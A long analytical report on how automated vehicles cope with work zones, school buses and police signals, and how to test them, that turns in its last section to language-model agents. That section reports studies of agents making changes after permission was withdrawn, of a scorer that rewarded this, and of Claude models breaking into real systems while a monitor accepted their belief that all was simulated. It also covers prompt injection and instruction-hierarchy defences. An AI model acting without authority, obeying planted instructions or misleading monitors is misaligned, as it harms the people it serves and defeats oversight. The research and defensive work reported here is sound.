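These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the cause or explained what the assistant saw or why the answer was wrong. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was in the US. Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and its American centres have the shorter delay.

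The record establishes a wrong answer in only one of the school-bus cases. Austin's school district had already documented 19 violations by November 24, 2025, when a federal official emailed Waymo about them. The email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), also mentions the district's request that Waymo keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating later incidents, including one on March 25, 2026.

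Waymo's 2025 recall made its cars prioritize waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. That priority has no effect if the car accepts an answer that the bus isn't loading, because the duty to wait then no longer applies. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

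All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin car followed such advice, even though it had stopped for the bus before it asked. One remedy is for the car to treat the assistant's answer as evidence and combine it with what it has already detected.

Suppose the car is 95 percent sure that the bus's signals are active, which is odds of 19 to 1, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. A "No" is 49 times as likely if the signals are off as if they are active, so it lowers the odds to about 0.39 to 1, a probability of 28 percent. That is far too high for driving past a bus full of children. A second "No" from another assistant would lower the probability to 0.8 percent if the two assistants' mistakes were independent. They wouldn't be if both saw the same blurred image, so the second assistant should get a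 different camera view or a few more seconds of video.

A single "Yes, wait" is enough to keep the car where it is.

### Hand control to a person in the car

A robotaxi passenger usually can't take the wheel, but a test driver or the owner of a partly automated car can. They are already in the car and have a better view than any remote assistant, but it is difficult to get their attention in time.

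Sanchez, Weaver and colleagues tested this for FHWA on a closed four-lane track in *Effects of Work Zone Infrastructure on Transitioning From Automated to Manual Driving*. Participants supervised a system that controlled the car at about 50 mph, and each passed twice through a work zone where a lane ended. The researchers simulated four kinds of work zone, from ordinary signs to equipment that sends details directly to the car, and gave drivers a basic message, a detailed message or none.

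The detailed messages tended to have more effect on switching off the assistance, merging into the open lane and attending to the car's display, but only for some drivers. The messages also differed in how early they arrived, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from the extra detail. The published summary doesn't give the number of participants or the effect sizes, so a designer can't use it to decide how many seconds of warning to allow.

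The participants were also supposed to watch the road throughout. A driver whose car lets them read or watch a film would probably need longer.

The warning signs before a freeway closure show roughly how much time a car has to ask its driver for help. Suppose the driver needs ten seconds to look up, understand the scene and take control. If the car is traveling at 65 mph and asks when it can read the sign nearest the taper, it will reach the taper in 12.4 seconds. That leaves the driver about 2.4 seconds after taking over, which is too little to find a gap and merge. If the car asks at the farthest of the three signs, the driver has about 44 seconds after taking over. If the closure is officially listed, the car could ask even earlier.

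Handovers may also bunch together, as requests did in San Francisco. In *Management of Connected and Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Mintsis, Rondinone and colleagues expect frequent handovers near work zones, where lane markings are ambiguous and traffic is complicated. Their 2021 study used a traffic simulator to test whether messages between vehicles and roadside equipment could help manage these handovers. A simulator can show how handovers affect traffic flow, but not how quickly a distracted person will react.

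### Obey officials, and give them someone to call

A police officer can change the rules, while remote assistants, remote drivers and people in the car can only interpret them. If an assistant has advised the car to go and an officer then raises a hand, the car should stop without asking anyone, because the situation has changed since the assistant gave that advice. In the traffic break on Interstate 280, a car that was unsure what the patrol cars were doing could have kept its place in the queue while it asked.

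When a person signals the car to do something normally forbidden, an assistant can help check who that person is by looking at the uniform and nearby vehicles or by calling the police dispatcher. But an officer clearing a path for an ambulance can't wait long. While the assistant checks, the car should at least move out of the way if it can do so legally and safely.

Officials also need a way to reach the company when gestures fail. Since July 1, 2026, California has required a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever a company's driverless cars are on public roads. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and know the situation around the car. An official standing beside the car must be able to reach them just as quickly through a two-way voice link. The California State Assembly paper sets out the other main rules for remote staff:

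| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Remote assistants | May give advice, new goals or new tasks, or alert the ADS that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, but may not drive |
| Remote drivers | May do part or all of the driving in real time, in circumstances the company has described to the DMV |
| Control | Both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions |
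| Licences | Both need a valid driving licence, which may come from another country |
| Working hours | Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but other remote drivers have no such limit |

The 30-second rule addresses the worst failure of the power cut, a caller's 53-minute wait, but it sets a deadline only for answering the call, not for moving the car. A company could answer every call in ten seconds and still leave a car blocking a fire engine while staff worked out how to move it. Regulators would learn more by also recording the time from the start of the call until the road is clear.

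The licence rule is a weak test of whether someone can understand an American work zone. Waymo trains its assistants in the Philippines on local road rules, and the wrong answer in Austin came from an assistant in Michigan. It would be more useful to show every assistant videos of flaggers, school buses and police officers, including poor-quality ones, and measure how often they answer correctly.

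The NTSB's account of a collision in Santa Monica shows remote staff and officials working together. A Waymo car braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. A geofencing directive would not have helped, because the car was already at the scene.

Road crews may have a harder time reaching the company. California's telephone line is for emergency response officials, which doesn't obviously include flaggers or site foremen. When a driverless car enters a lane they have closed, crews may have to call the police and wait for an officer to call the company. A number on the car that crews could also use would avoid that delay.

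## Test unfamiliar rule changes before deployment

Developers can find many of these failures before a car carries passengers. But once they have studied a failure and fixed it, that change is no longer unfamiliar to the car, so a test programme has to keep some changes hidden from the people who build it. One workable procedure is:

1. List the kinds of change that the signage standard allows and that have caused known failures.
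2. Vary each one, and pair it with a lookalike that binds nobody.
3. Set some kinds aside before development starts.
4. Test the rest in simulation, then on a closed track, then on public roads, with a written pass mark for each stage.
5. Use the kinds set aside once, before the car goes on public roads.
6. Keep counting errors after release, and agree in advance on what would take the cars off the road.

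### List the changes and vary them

FHWA's 54 typical layouts are a good start, but many of them require much the same driving. *Towards the Safe Operation of Autonomous Vehicles in Work Zones* (Sahu, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a taxonomy of work zones and discusses what a car needs to perceive and plan in them. *WZPlanner* (Sahu and colleagues) groups its simulated layouts into families such as lane changes, merges, exits, detours and forks. Layouts in one family change the drivable road in a similar way, so they may need similar behaviour.

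Those families all involve changes to the car's path. A tester should add rule changes that don't alter the path, such as a temporary speed limit or a flagger showing STOP beside a green light.

Past failures can also serve as test cases. In U.S. DOT's *Automated Driving System-Work Zones Technical Peer Exchange* (2024), the notes from a meeting between road agencies and researchers, an Austin official describes a collision that happened after a work zone had ended. The vehicle behaved as if the zone were still there and tried to avoid a reopened lane.

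| Known failure | Test to add |
|---|---|
| Cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp | A ramp with closure signs and no cones in view |
| Cars in the Bay Area drove between cones | A vehicle merging in front of the car beside a taper |
| A car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a traffic break | Patrol cars holding back traffic, without cones or signs |
| A vehicle in Austin avoided a reopened lane | The same road before and after the crew leaves |
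| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus | An assistant who deliberately answers "No" when the truth is "Yes" |
| A power cut caused a spike in requests for help | Hundreds of simulated cars asking at once |

The tester then varies the conditions. Suppose there are 20 kinds of change and six conditions with two settings each: day or night, dry or wet, all signs present or one missing, old lane lines visible or removed, workers present or absent, and light or heavy traffic. Testing every combination would take 20 × 2⁶ = 1,280 runs, which is easy in a simulator but very slow on a track. Six well-chosen runs per kind of change, or 120 in total, can cover every pair of settings at least once. They can still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a missing sign on a wet night.

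### Pair each change with a lookalike

A car that stops for every cone would pass any test made up entirely of real closures. To catch this, each authorised change needs a partner that looks similar but has no force:

| Authorised change | Lookalike |
|---|---|
| A taper closes the right lane | The same cones stand in stacks on the verge |
| A flagger shows SLOW and beckons | A worker carries the paddle back to a truck |
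| A temporary sign lowers the speed limit | The same sign lies face up on a trailer |
| A roadside unit sends a current closure message | A unit in a parking lot sends last week's message |
| A dispatcher sends a geofencing directive | A stranger sends one with the same wording |

The two halves of a pair should differ as little as possible. If the real closure is always at night and the stacked cones are always in sunshine, a car could pass by telling night from day. Testers should count a pair as passed only if the car handles both halves correctly. A car that always stops would then score zero instead of 50 percent.

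Some test pairs are unfair because the car has no way to tell the two cases apart. An abandoned taper can look exactly like an active one, and without a listing or message that distinguishes them, the car should stay out of the blocked lane in both cases. The tester can either give the car a source that shows which taper is active or accept the cautious response to both.

### Score the two errors separately

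Suppose two systems each face 100 active closures and 100 lookalikes:

| | Missed changes | False alarms | Correct cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 1 | 19 | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Bold system | 19 | 1 | 180 of 200 | 90% |

The two systems are equally accurate, but the bold one drives into almost a fifth of the closures. Using the earlier illustrative values of 200 units of harm for a missed change and 20 for a needless stop, the cautious system does 580 units of harm in this test and the bold one does 3,820.

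It would be a mistake to choose the cautious system on that basis alone, because real roads don't have one lookalike per closure. If a car meets 50 lookalikes for every active closure, the expected harm per closure is:

- Cautious: 0.01 × 200 + 50 × 0.19 × 20 = 192 units
- Bold: 0.19 × 200 + 50 × 0.01 × 20 = 48 units

With these penalties, the cautious system is better only when there are fewer than ten lookalikes per closure. If the penalty for a missed change is 2,000 units, to reflect the danger to workers, the cautious system is better up to 100 lookalikes per closure. If the penalty for a missed change stays at 200 but both systems only slow down for lookalikes, with a penalty of one unit each time, it is better up to 200. An assessor therefore needs both error rates, the car's response in each case, and an estimate of how often the car will meet each kind of scene. Neither system in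 this example is fit for release, because the cautious one would keep blocking traffic and the other would endanger road crews.

### Score recognition, response and escalation separately

Accuracy also hides why a car succeeded. Suppose another system meets 100 active closures, and the testers compare its driving with its internal record of which lanes were closed:

| | Right response | Wrong response | Total |
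|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the closure | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Did not recognise it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

In six cases the car recognised the closure and still drove into it, so better cameras would not have helped. In four others it stayed out without recognising the closure, perhaps because it followed the car ahead. The recognition score should count those four as failures, because on an empty road the car would probably have driven in.

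Testers should score escalation separately, recording how often the car asked for help when it needed it, how often it asked needlessly, and whether it waited somewhere safe. A car that asks about every closure may respond perfectly only because its human assistants recognise every closure for it, so testers should report results with and without help. They should also delay some of the assistants' answers and falsify others. A car that has stopped for a school bus and drives on after one false "No" fails the test, even if it asked at the right moment.

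### Keep some kinds of change out of development

Developers often test a model on a random tenth of their data. With driving data this can be far too easy, because a test frame may have been recorded a fraction of a second after a training frame. In *WZPlanner*, Sahu and colleagues used random splits for their early experiments and later added 11,729 frames from four simulated towns kept out of training, where the model's scores fell steeply.

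To test how a self-driving car handles an unfamiliar rule change, developers have to hold out a whole kind of change, because a new town only tests whether the car can handle a new place. For example, the training data, the simulator and the engineers' own test drives might all exclude layouts that send traffic onto the opposite side of the road. Developers can then reasonably pass a car that slows down, stays out of the closed area and asks for help, since nobody taught it the right path.

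The held-out cases become less reliable the more often a team uses them to compare versions, even if nobody trains on them. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of its software, each of which would pass 95 percent of cases in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the best version will usually score 98 or 99 by luck. The team would release that version believing it had cut the failure rate by more than half.

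An outside assessor should therefore keep the held-out cases, report only pass or fail, and retire each case after use. Retired cases are still useful for checking that a new version hasn't brought back an old fault. New cases can come from incident reports, other states' manuals and crews' accounts of unusual jobs.

### WorkIng: one German motorway and 24 simulated scenarios

The newest public benchmark for highway work zones, WorkIng, appeared in October 2026. Xie and colleagues built it in two parts. For the real part, they drove 32 kilometres on a German motorway, 19.3 by day and 12.7 by night. They drove out and back through six to seven kilometres of construction, where one carriageway was closed and all traffic used the other. They recorded the drive with six cameras, a lidar and precise satellite positioning, and annotators drew 227,399 three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, people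 and barriers.

The simulated part of the benchmark has six layouts: a closed lane, several closed lanes, traffic on the opposite carriageway, work in the middle of the road, a lane shift and work on the shoulder. Each layout has left-hand and right-hand versions, either with a clear view or with a vehicle ahead that hides the signs, which makes 24 scenarios. A setting changes the signs, cones and lane markings to match Australian, Chinese, Nordic, American, general European, or German, Austrian and Swiss practice. The simulator also has 30 kinds of debris, such as boxes and rubbish bags, which are useful as noise. However, all six layouts are work zones, so the benchmark has no matched lookalikes.

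Xie and colleagues tested two published driving models, UniAD and VAD. They checked whether the paths the models planned on recorded drives would hit anything. They also let the models drive in simulation, where a bad decision changed what happened next.

| Test | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path hits something two seconds ahead, real road by day | 5.97% | 5.13% |
| The same by night | 4.84% | 4.76% |
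| Share of the simulated route completed | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Infraction score in simulation (1 means no offences) | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The first two rows are not crash rates, because a real car would revise its path many times in two seconds. The last two rows show that one model drove more boldly and the other more carefully. The overall driving scores, which combine progress and infractions, were 0.65 and 0.63, and Xie and colleagues rightly decline to rank the models on that difference. The difference comes from a single run of 85 routes, only 48 of which had work zones.

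WorkIng is a weaker test of unfamiliar changes than its size suggests. Xie and colleagues cut the real recordings into 100 pieces, averaging about 320 metres of road, and assigned each piece to training or testing. A test piece can therefore come from the same construction site as the training pieces, a few hundred metres further on. The simulated test uses a town that was not in the training data, but the same six layouts. The night recordings contain only two tracked pedestrians, so the researchers left pedestrians out of the night scores for object detection, which therefore don't measure how well a detector finds road workers in the dark.

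### What a simulator leaves out

WorkIng shows the risk of relying on simulation alone. A lidar detector that Xie and colleagues trained only on simulated data scored 95 out of 100 in simulation but 18 on the real motorway by day. The two scores cover slightly different types of object, but that can't explain such a large gap. A developer who tested only in the simulator would have approved a detector that hardly worked on the road.

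The driving models had the same problem. When UniAD was trained only in simulation, its planned paths on the real motorway by day were off by an average of 7.6 metres, compared with 0.7 metres after training on real drives, and its collision rate was about three times as high. Adding simulated data to the real data, however, cut UniAD's average daytime collision rate from 2.14 to 1.17 percent.

A simulator also contains only what its builders know how to model. Its flaggers signal clearly, its drivers behave as programmed, and nobody walks into the road for a reason the builders didn't foresee. Sometimes the test setup also does part of the car's job. In *WZPlanner*'s simulated drives, a separate lidar program slowed or stopped the car for obstacles, and every model received a command to go left, right or straight on. The results are therefore good evidence about the path the model chose,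 but much weaker evidence about whether it would have stopped or found a detour unaided.

### Pennsylvania's tests in four stages

Pennsylvania has the most fully documented plan for taking one car through every stage. According to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*, the state transportation department received a federal grant of $8,409,444 to find out whether three aids help automated cars through work zones:

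- **Connectivity:** radio equipment on cones, workers and work vehicles tells the car where they are.
- **Visibility:** special coatings make lane markings and work-zone equipment easier for sensors to detect.
- **Mapping:** a van from Penn State University maps the work zone in detail before the car arrives.

*Testing Plan for the Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones* (Beers, Rasbach and Petrie, 2022) describes four stages of testing: experiments to set up the equipment, simulation, a closed track, and limited tests on public roads. Before the Carnegie Mellon University car could move to the next stage, it had to complete every planned scenario and the project team had to approve the results. If the team changed the system after testing began, it had to repeat the completed tests. This rule is strict but sensible, since Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after an update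 to a different part of the software.

The plan is to test every combination of aids, by day and by night, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Testing them all on 19 track layouts takes at least 304 runs. Each aid is on in half the runs and off in the other half, so all 304 help to measure its effect. The team can also check whether one aid's effect depends on another, for example whether the coatings help only when there is no map. The team also planned to test five of the layouts on public roads, for another 80 runs.

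Beers and colleagues could not simulate the coatings because nobody had a model of how sensors respond to them. On the track, they allowed no other vehicles near the car and assumed that every object stood still. Keeping other vehicles away protected people from an experimental car, but it meant the tests could not include a vehicle merging beside the taper, the kind of hazard that may have sent Waymo's cars between the cones.

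By February 2024 the team had tested 16 scenarios in simulation and on the track and was preparing for public roads. U.S. DOT's *PennDOT Tests Safe the Integration of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* describes two of the track tests, one with a closure that shifted traffic by two lanes and one with a single lane that both directions shared under a traffic signal. The team ran each test with and without radio messages, but the article does not compare the results.

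The most useful published finding comes from informal comments by the Penn State team at the 2024 meeting. The team said it could not rely on signs at night and in bad weather, and had depended more on the detailed map and the radio equipment. These aids evidently helped this car, but few real work zones have either, so the runs without any aids matter most for a driverless taxi.

The project's public pages still don't include measured effects. On the project's wiki, *Project activity by topic* lists the results for the vehicle, the coatings and the radio equipment as "to be added". An older version of PennDOT's project page links to a "Final Report" but lists it among the planning documents, so it may not be the evaluation the department promised for the end of the project.

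The paper that contains the taxonomy fills part of this gap. Two of its authors, Raj Rajkumar and Sean Brennan, worked on the Pennsylvania project. Sahu and colleagues tested their methods in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads, in more than 20 scenarios that PennDOT specified. Their car switched between following the map, the lane lines and the edge of the work zone. This switching makes the car's decisions easy to inspect, but the car will follow the wrong guide if it misidentifies the situation. The researchers offer videos as evidence that safe navigation is feasible. Videos of successful drives can show this, but they can't show how often the car fails.

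Researchers at Virginia Tech had a similar problem with flaggers, whose paddles their car read with varying accuracy. They put a motion sensor on the paddle's pole and had the flagger's vest transmit which side was showing. This worked around the problem in the demonstration, but the car will still have it with any flagger who lacks the sensor. The team also told U.S. DOT that the tests did not represent public traffic, because the road was closed to other drivers.

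### How many clean work zones are enough?

Suppose a car passes *n* work zones without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean record in 300 zones supports a failure rate below 1 percent, and it takes 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1 percent. If the car fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so it takes about 474 zones to support a rate below 1 percent.

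Penn State's *Introduction to the Project* gives the project's goal as matching attentive human drivers. Nobody knows how often such drivers enter closed lanes by mistake. If they did so once in 10,000 closures, a developer's cars would have to pass 30,000 closures without that mistake to show that they do no worse. One test car passing 20 different closures a day would need about four years.

Most test programmes also have fewer independent trials than runs. Cars with the same software in the same zone will usually all succeed or all fail, as the seven entries on May 18 suggest. If a developer makes *m* runs in each zone and the results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

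n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Take 300 clean runs, with ten in each of 30 zones:

| Correlation within a zone | Effective trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 (all ten always agree) | 30 | 10% |

Pennsylvania's 304 planned track runs repeat 19 layouts with one car. If the result depended only on the layout, a perfect record would support a failure rate below about 15 percent, rather than the rate below 1 percent that 304 independent runs would support. The plan was meant to compare the aids, so this is not a criticism of it.

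The bound also applies only to the kinds of zone in the sample. A test on 300 long-term freeway closures gives no bound for a zone set up by a utility crew that arrives at midnight with four cones. A developer who wants to show a rate below 1 percent for each of ten kinds needs 3,000 clean zones, plus 3,000 lookalikes to support the same claim about false alarms.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A car that fails in 1 percent of zones has a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-zone test by luck. If the company makes changes that don't help and restarts the test after each one, the car has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The assessor should therefore see every attempt. Even a good car, one that fails in only 0.1 percent of zones, would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

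### Set the pass marks

These pass marks are illustrative, but they fit the arithmetic above:

| Stage | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,000 different active closures and as many lookalikes | No missed changes, and needless stops at no more than 1% of lookalikes |
| Closed track | 120 runs that cover every pair of conditions, and their lookalikes | No missed changes, and results that match the simulator's predictions |
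| Held-out kinds | At least ten kinds, in simulation and on the track | The car stays out of every closed area, with or without help |
| Public road with a test driver | 300 different active closures and 300 lookalikes | No missed changes, with every takeover reviewed |

Comparing the track results with the simulator's predictions may be the most valuable part of the track stage. If the simulator predicted that the car would pass a wet night-time taper but the car fails it on the track, the developers have reason to doubt the 3,000 simulated results too.

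On public roads, an early takeover should count as a failure unless the log shows that the car had already begun the right response. Testers should also not favor easy conditions. In another project, on automated work trucks, the Virginia Tech team worked between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and avoided heavy rain and fog. These precautions make sense in early research, but a company that plans to run taxis at night has to test them at night.

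### What the safety standards require

Three standards cover this kind of testing, and none of them specifies how many work zones a car must pass.

**ISO 34502** describes how to test automated driving by scenario on limited-access highways. It groups the sources of danger into problems with perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control, and tests whether the car avoids foreseeable crashes that a competent, careful driver could prevent. It suits a freeway taper well. But a car can pass a test built around preventable crashes even if it drives smoothly through an empty closed lane, so developers need to add that as a separate failure.

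ISO 21448 deals with hazards that come from an inadequate design rather than a malfunction. It divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and justify the level of risk it accepts. Testing on held-out kinds of change gives a rough measure of how far that search has progressed. If the car fails on four out of ten, the developer's list of hazards is far from complete.

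UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It lets the developer choose the tests and pass marks but calls for independent assessment and continued safety measurement after release. This flexibility suits work zones, which vary too much for a fixed list of tests, but a developer can keep a weak pass mark unless the assessor is willing to challenge it.

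### Monitor after release, and decide in advance when to stop

Even careful testing will miss some failures that are too rare to detect without a large fleet. The operator should keep comparing its cars' logs with the road agency's closures, and count multiple entries into the same closure as one event.

Suppose the company has promised that its fleet will wrongly enter no more than one in 10,000 closures, and the fleet meets 5,000 closures a week. At that rate, the company should expect one wrongful entry every two weeks on average. About 9 percent of weeks will have two or more, but only 1.4 percent will have three or more, so three in one week is good evidence that the company is no longer keeping its promise.

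Austin has a simpler rule that doesn't need a rate. After a second incident at the same location, city staff walk around the site with the operator and may put up a sign or agree on an area for the cars to avoid. Texas law doesn't let the city regulate the cars, so this depends on goodwill. The city also expects operators to report incidents immediately and keep the video for at least three months.

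Conditions for withdrawal could combine both approaches:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A car enters a closed lane | Keep the fleet away from that closure and find the cause |
| A car enters at speed while workers are present | Suspend driverless service on that type of road |
| Cars enter three separate closures in a week | Suspend driverless service on that type of road, even if nobody was hurt |
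| A fault returns after the company has reported it fixed, as happened after Waymo's recall | Suspend service and repeat every test stage under an outside assessor |
| Needless stops exceed the agreed limit, or block an emergency vehicle | Restrict the area or the number of cars until the rate falls |
| The operator can no longer compare its logs with the agency's closures | Avoid work zones until it can |

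The company and the regulator should agree on these conditions before release, when neither knows which ones will apply. After release, each suspension costs the company money, and it is easy to find a reason to treat the latest event as an exception.

The main objection to strict conditions is that they could take cars off the road that are safer overall than human drivers. Limiting the suspension to one type of road answers much of this objection, because the cars can keep working wherever their record is good. More of the objection remains if passengers drive themselves on the freeway instead, and a regulator should weigh that risk when deciding how long a suspension lasts.

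The cars should have to pass a test on closures that the engineers haven't seen before they return to service. Repeating the layout that caused the suspension would show very little, since the developers will have trained the software on it many times by then.

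## Apply the steps to software agents

An online shop uses a software agent, built on a language model, to handle refunds. The agent may issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, and a manager must approve anything larger. At six on a Friday evening, the agent opens a shared document to look up a returns address. According to a new line in the document, refunds of up to $500 need no approval until midnight on Sunday because a batch of headphones is faulty. A customer is asking for a $400 refund.

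If a manager who is allowed to change the limit wrote the line, it is an authorised rule change, and turning the customer away would be a missed change. If a customer wrote it, or it is left over from last year's recall, it is noise, and paying would be a false alarm.

### Find out that the rule has changed

The shop could also change the limit without telling the agent. Early research studied such silent changes. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced simulated grid worlds whose rules change after an agent has learned them. In the paper's test, an agent had to choose between two keys to open a door on a six-by-six grid. After the agent had practised for 500,000 steps, the researchers switched which key worked.

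After the switch, the agent's reward fell to 0.05, barely above the zero an agent earns by moving at random. The reward took about 300,000 more steps to level off at 0.8, which was still lower than before. A shop could not let an agent get refunds wrong for that long.

Some changes never cause a failure that the agent could learn from. In NovGrid, an agent that has learned to fetch a key may keep fetching it after the door is left unlocked. Similarly, if the payment system's limit silently rises to $500, the refund agent may keep asking managers for approvals it no longer needs. If the system instead started to reject anything above $50, the agent would find out at the first rejection.

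Newer agents adapt much faster. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes its beliefs as explicit rules, drops a rule when the evidence contradicts it, and experiments to find a replacement. In runs of 40 episodes, the key that opens the door changes after the 20th, and the agent solves most episodes both before and after the change. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) studies the same problem in business software whose rules change without notice. It scores the rules the agent lists rather than the actions it takes, which is sensible because an outdated rule can stay in the list for weeks before it causes a bad decision.

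Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether current models notice that they have lost permission. The agents had 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record or service, and their instructions allowed the change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent went ahead without authority:

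| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the tasks. Many failures in the first column were unavoidable because the agent could not find out that the owner had withdrawn an approval. But an agent that looked again could have seen 14 of the silent changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of those cases and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models used it in half of their runs or fewer. A shop that changes a limit should therefore send its agents a notice rather than count on them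 to check.

An agent that receives the new rule may keep applying part of the old one. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned 627 tasks into conversations in which the user revised the request. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as withdrawn instructions accumulated. In a separate test, a program that kept an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467.

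An agent can also have good evidence and discount it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models tended to disregard or misread the signs of this. Separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same outputs without the history of the task. A check by a fresh copy might therefore help, provided that it sees the raw evidence. One monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the conclusion that everything was simulated.

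### A payment that goes through may still be forbidden

In NovGrid, an agent can find the right key by trial and error, because whichever key opens the door is the right one, no matter who changed the lock. The refund agent can't learn its limit this way. If it sends $400 and the payment succeeds, it learns only that the payment system will process $400, which may be more than the shop allows.

Tests of agents often reflect the same confusion. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks, including a product return, from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. He added a permission that the account owner could withdraw, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change to the account. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma each completed all three tasks anyway, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. Training an agent on that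 score would reward it for ignoring a withdrawn permission.

When people correct an agent, it also matters whether they have authority over the policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) studies agents that refine their reading of a written policy when somebody corrects them. This should work well if the corrections come from the people who set the policy. But an agent that learns from every correction will also learn from a customer who writes "your limit is out of date".

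### Decide whose instruction counts

In a **prompt injection**, someone plants text where an agent will read it, such as an email or a shared file, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. The attack is hard to rule out because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, a language model receives its instructions and data together in one context.

The usual defence is an **instruction hierarchy**, which ranks instructions by source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the system message first, then user messages, then the output of tools such as web searches. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and to ignore or refuse the others. To simplify, they assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in tool output.

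The shared document reaches the refund agent through a tool, so its text has the lowest rank. Under the 2024 training, the ideal response is to ignore the notice, even if the head of customer service wrote it. An agent that does this would never act on a forged notice, but it would also miss every genuine one.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a more exact rule for the order that OpenAI now uses, which is system, developer, user, tool. Start with the set *B* of all possible responses and go down the ranking. If *C* is the set of responses that the next source accepts, then

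new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response remains; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose the developer's instruction allows only payments of up to $100. An instruction in the document to pay this customer $400 conflicts with that limit, so the agent ignores it. An instruction to pay nobody more than $50 is compatible, so the agent follows it. Taken literally, the rule lets any text the agent reads lower the limit but not raise it. This is the earlier asymmetry between restrictions and permissions, and it has the same weakness, because anyone who can write "$0" in the document can stop all refunds.

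The hierarchy ranks text by the channel it arrives through, so a manager and a prankster who use the same channel get the same rank. The shop can solve this by having the developer specify in the instruction where the current limit is kept, such as a policy register that only managers can edit. An agent that follows the register is then obeying the developer. The line in the shared document becomes a reason to check the register, much as a stray cone is a reason to look for a taper.

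Two proposals show what a register could contain. *Anumati* (2026) describes a machine-readable policy with a version number, a publisher, a start date and the version it replaces. Its main fields don't include an end date, which a weekend limit needs. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), the owner signs each version, and each version contains a fingerprint of the one before, so software can reject an outdated copy. A valid signature doesn't prove that the content is right, as with signed messages from the roadside.

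### Measure both kinds of error

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested agents on genuine and false instructions together. Each of their 60 tasks needs at least one genuine instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in first. Combining these tasks with planted instructions gives 560 attack cases. These are some of the results, all for GPT-4o except the last row:

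| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Mark outside text as untrusted (Spotlighting) | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| Filter out suspicious text (ProtectAI) | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Fix the plan before reading anything (CaMeL) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan first, then check changes (DRIFT) | 30% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Model trained to resist (Meta SecAlign) | 55% | 53% | 9% |

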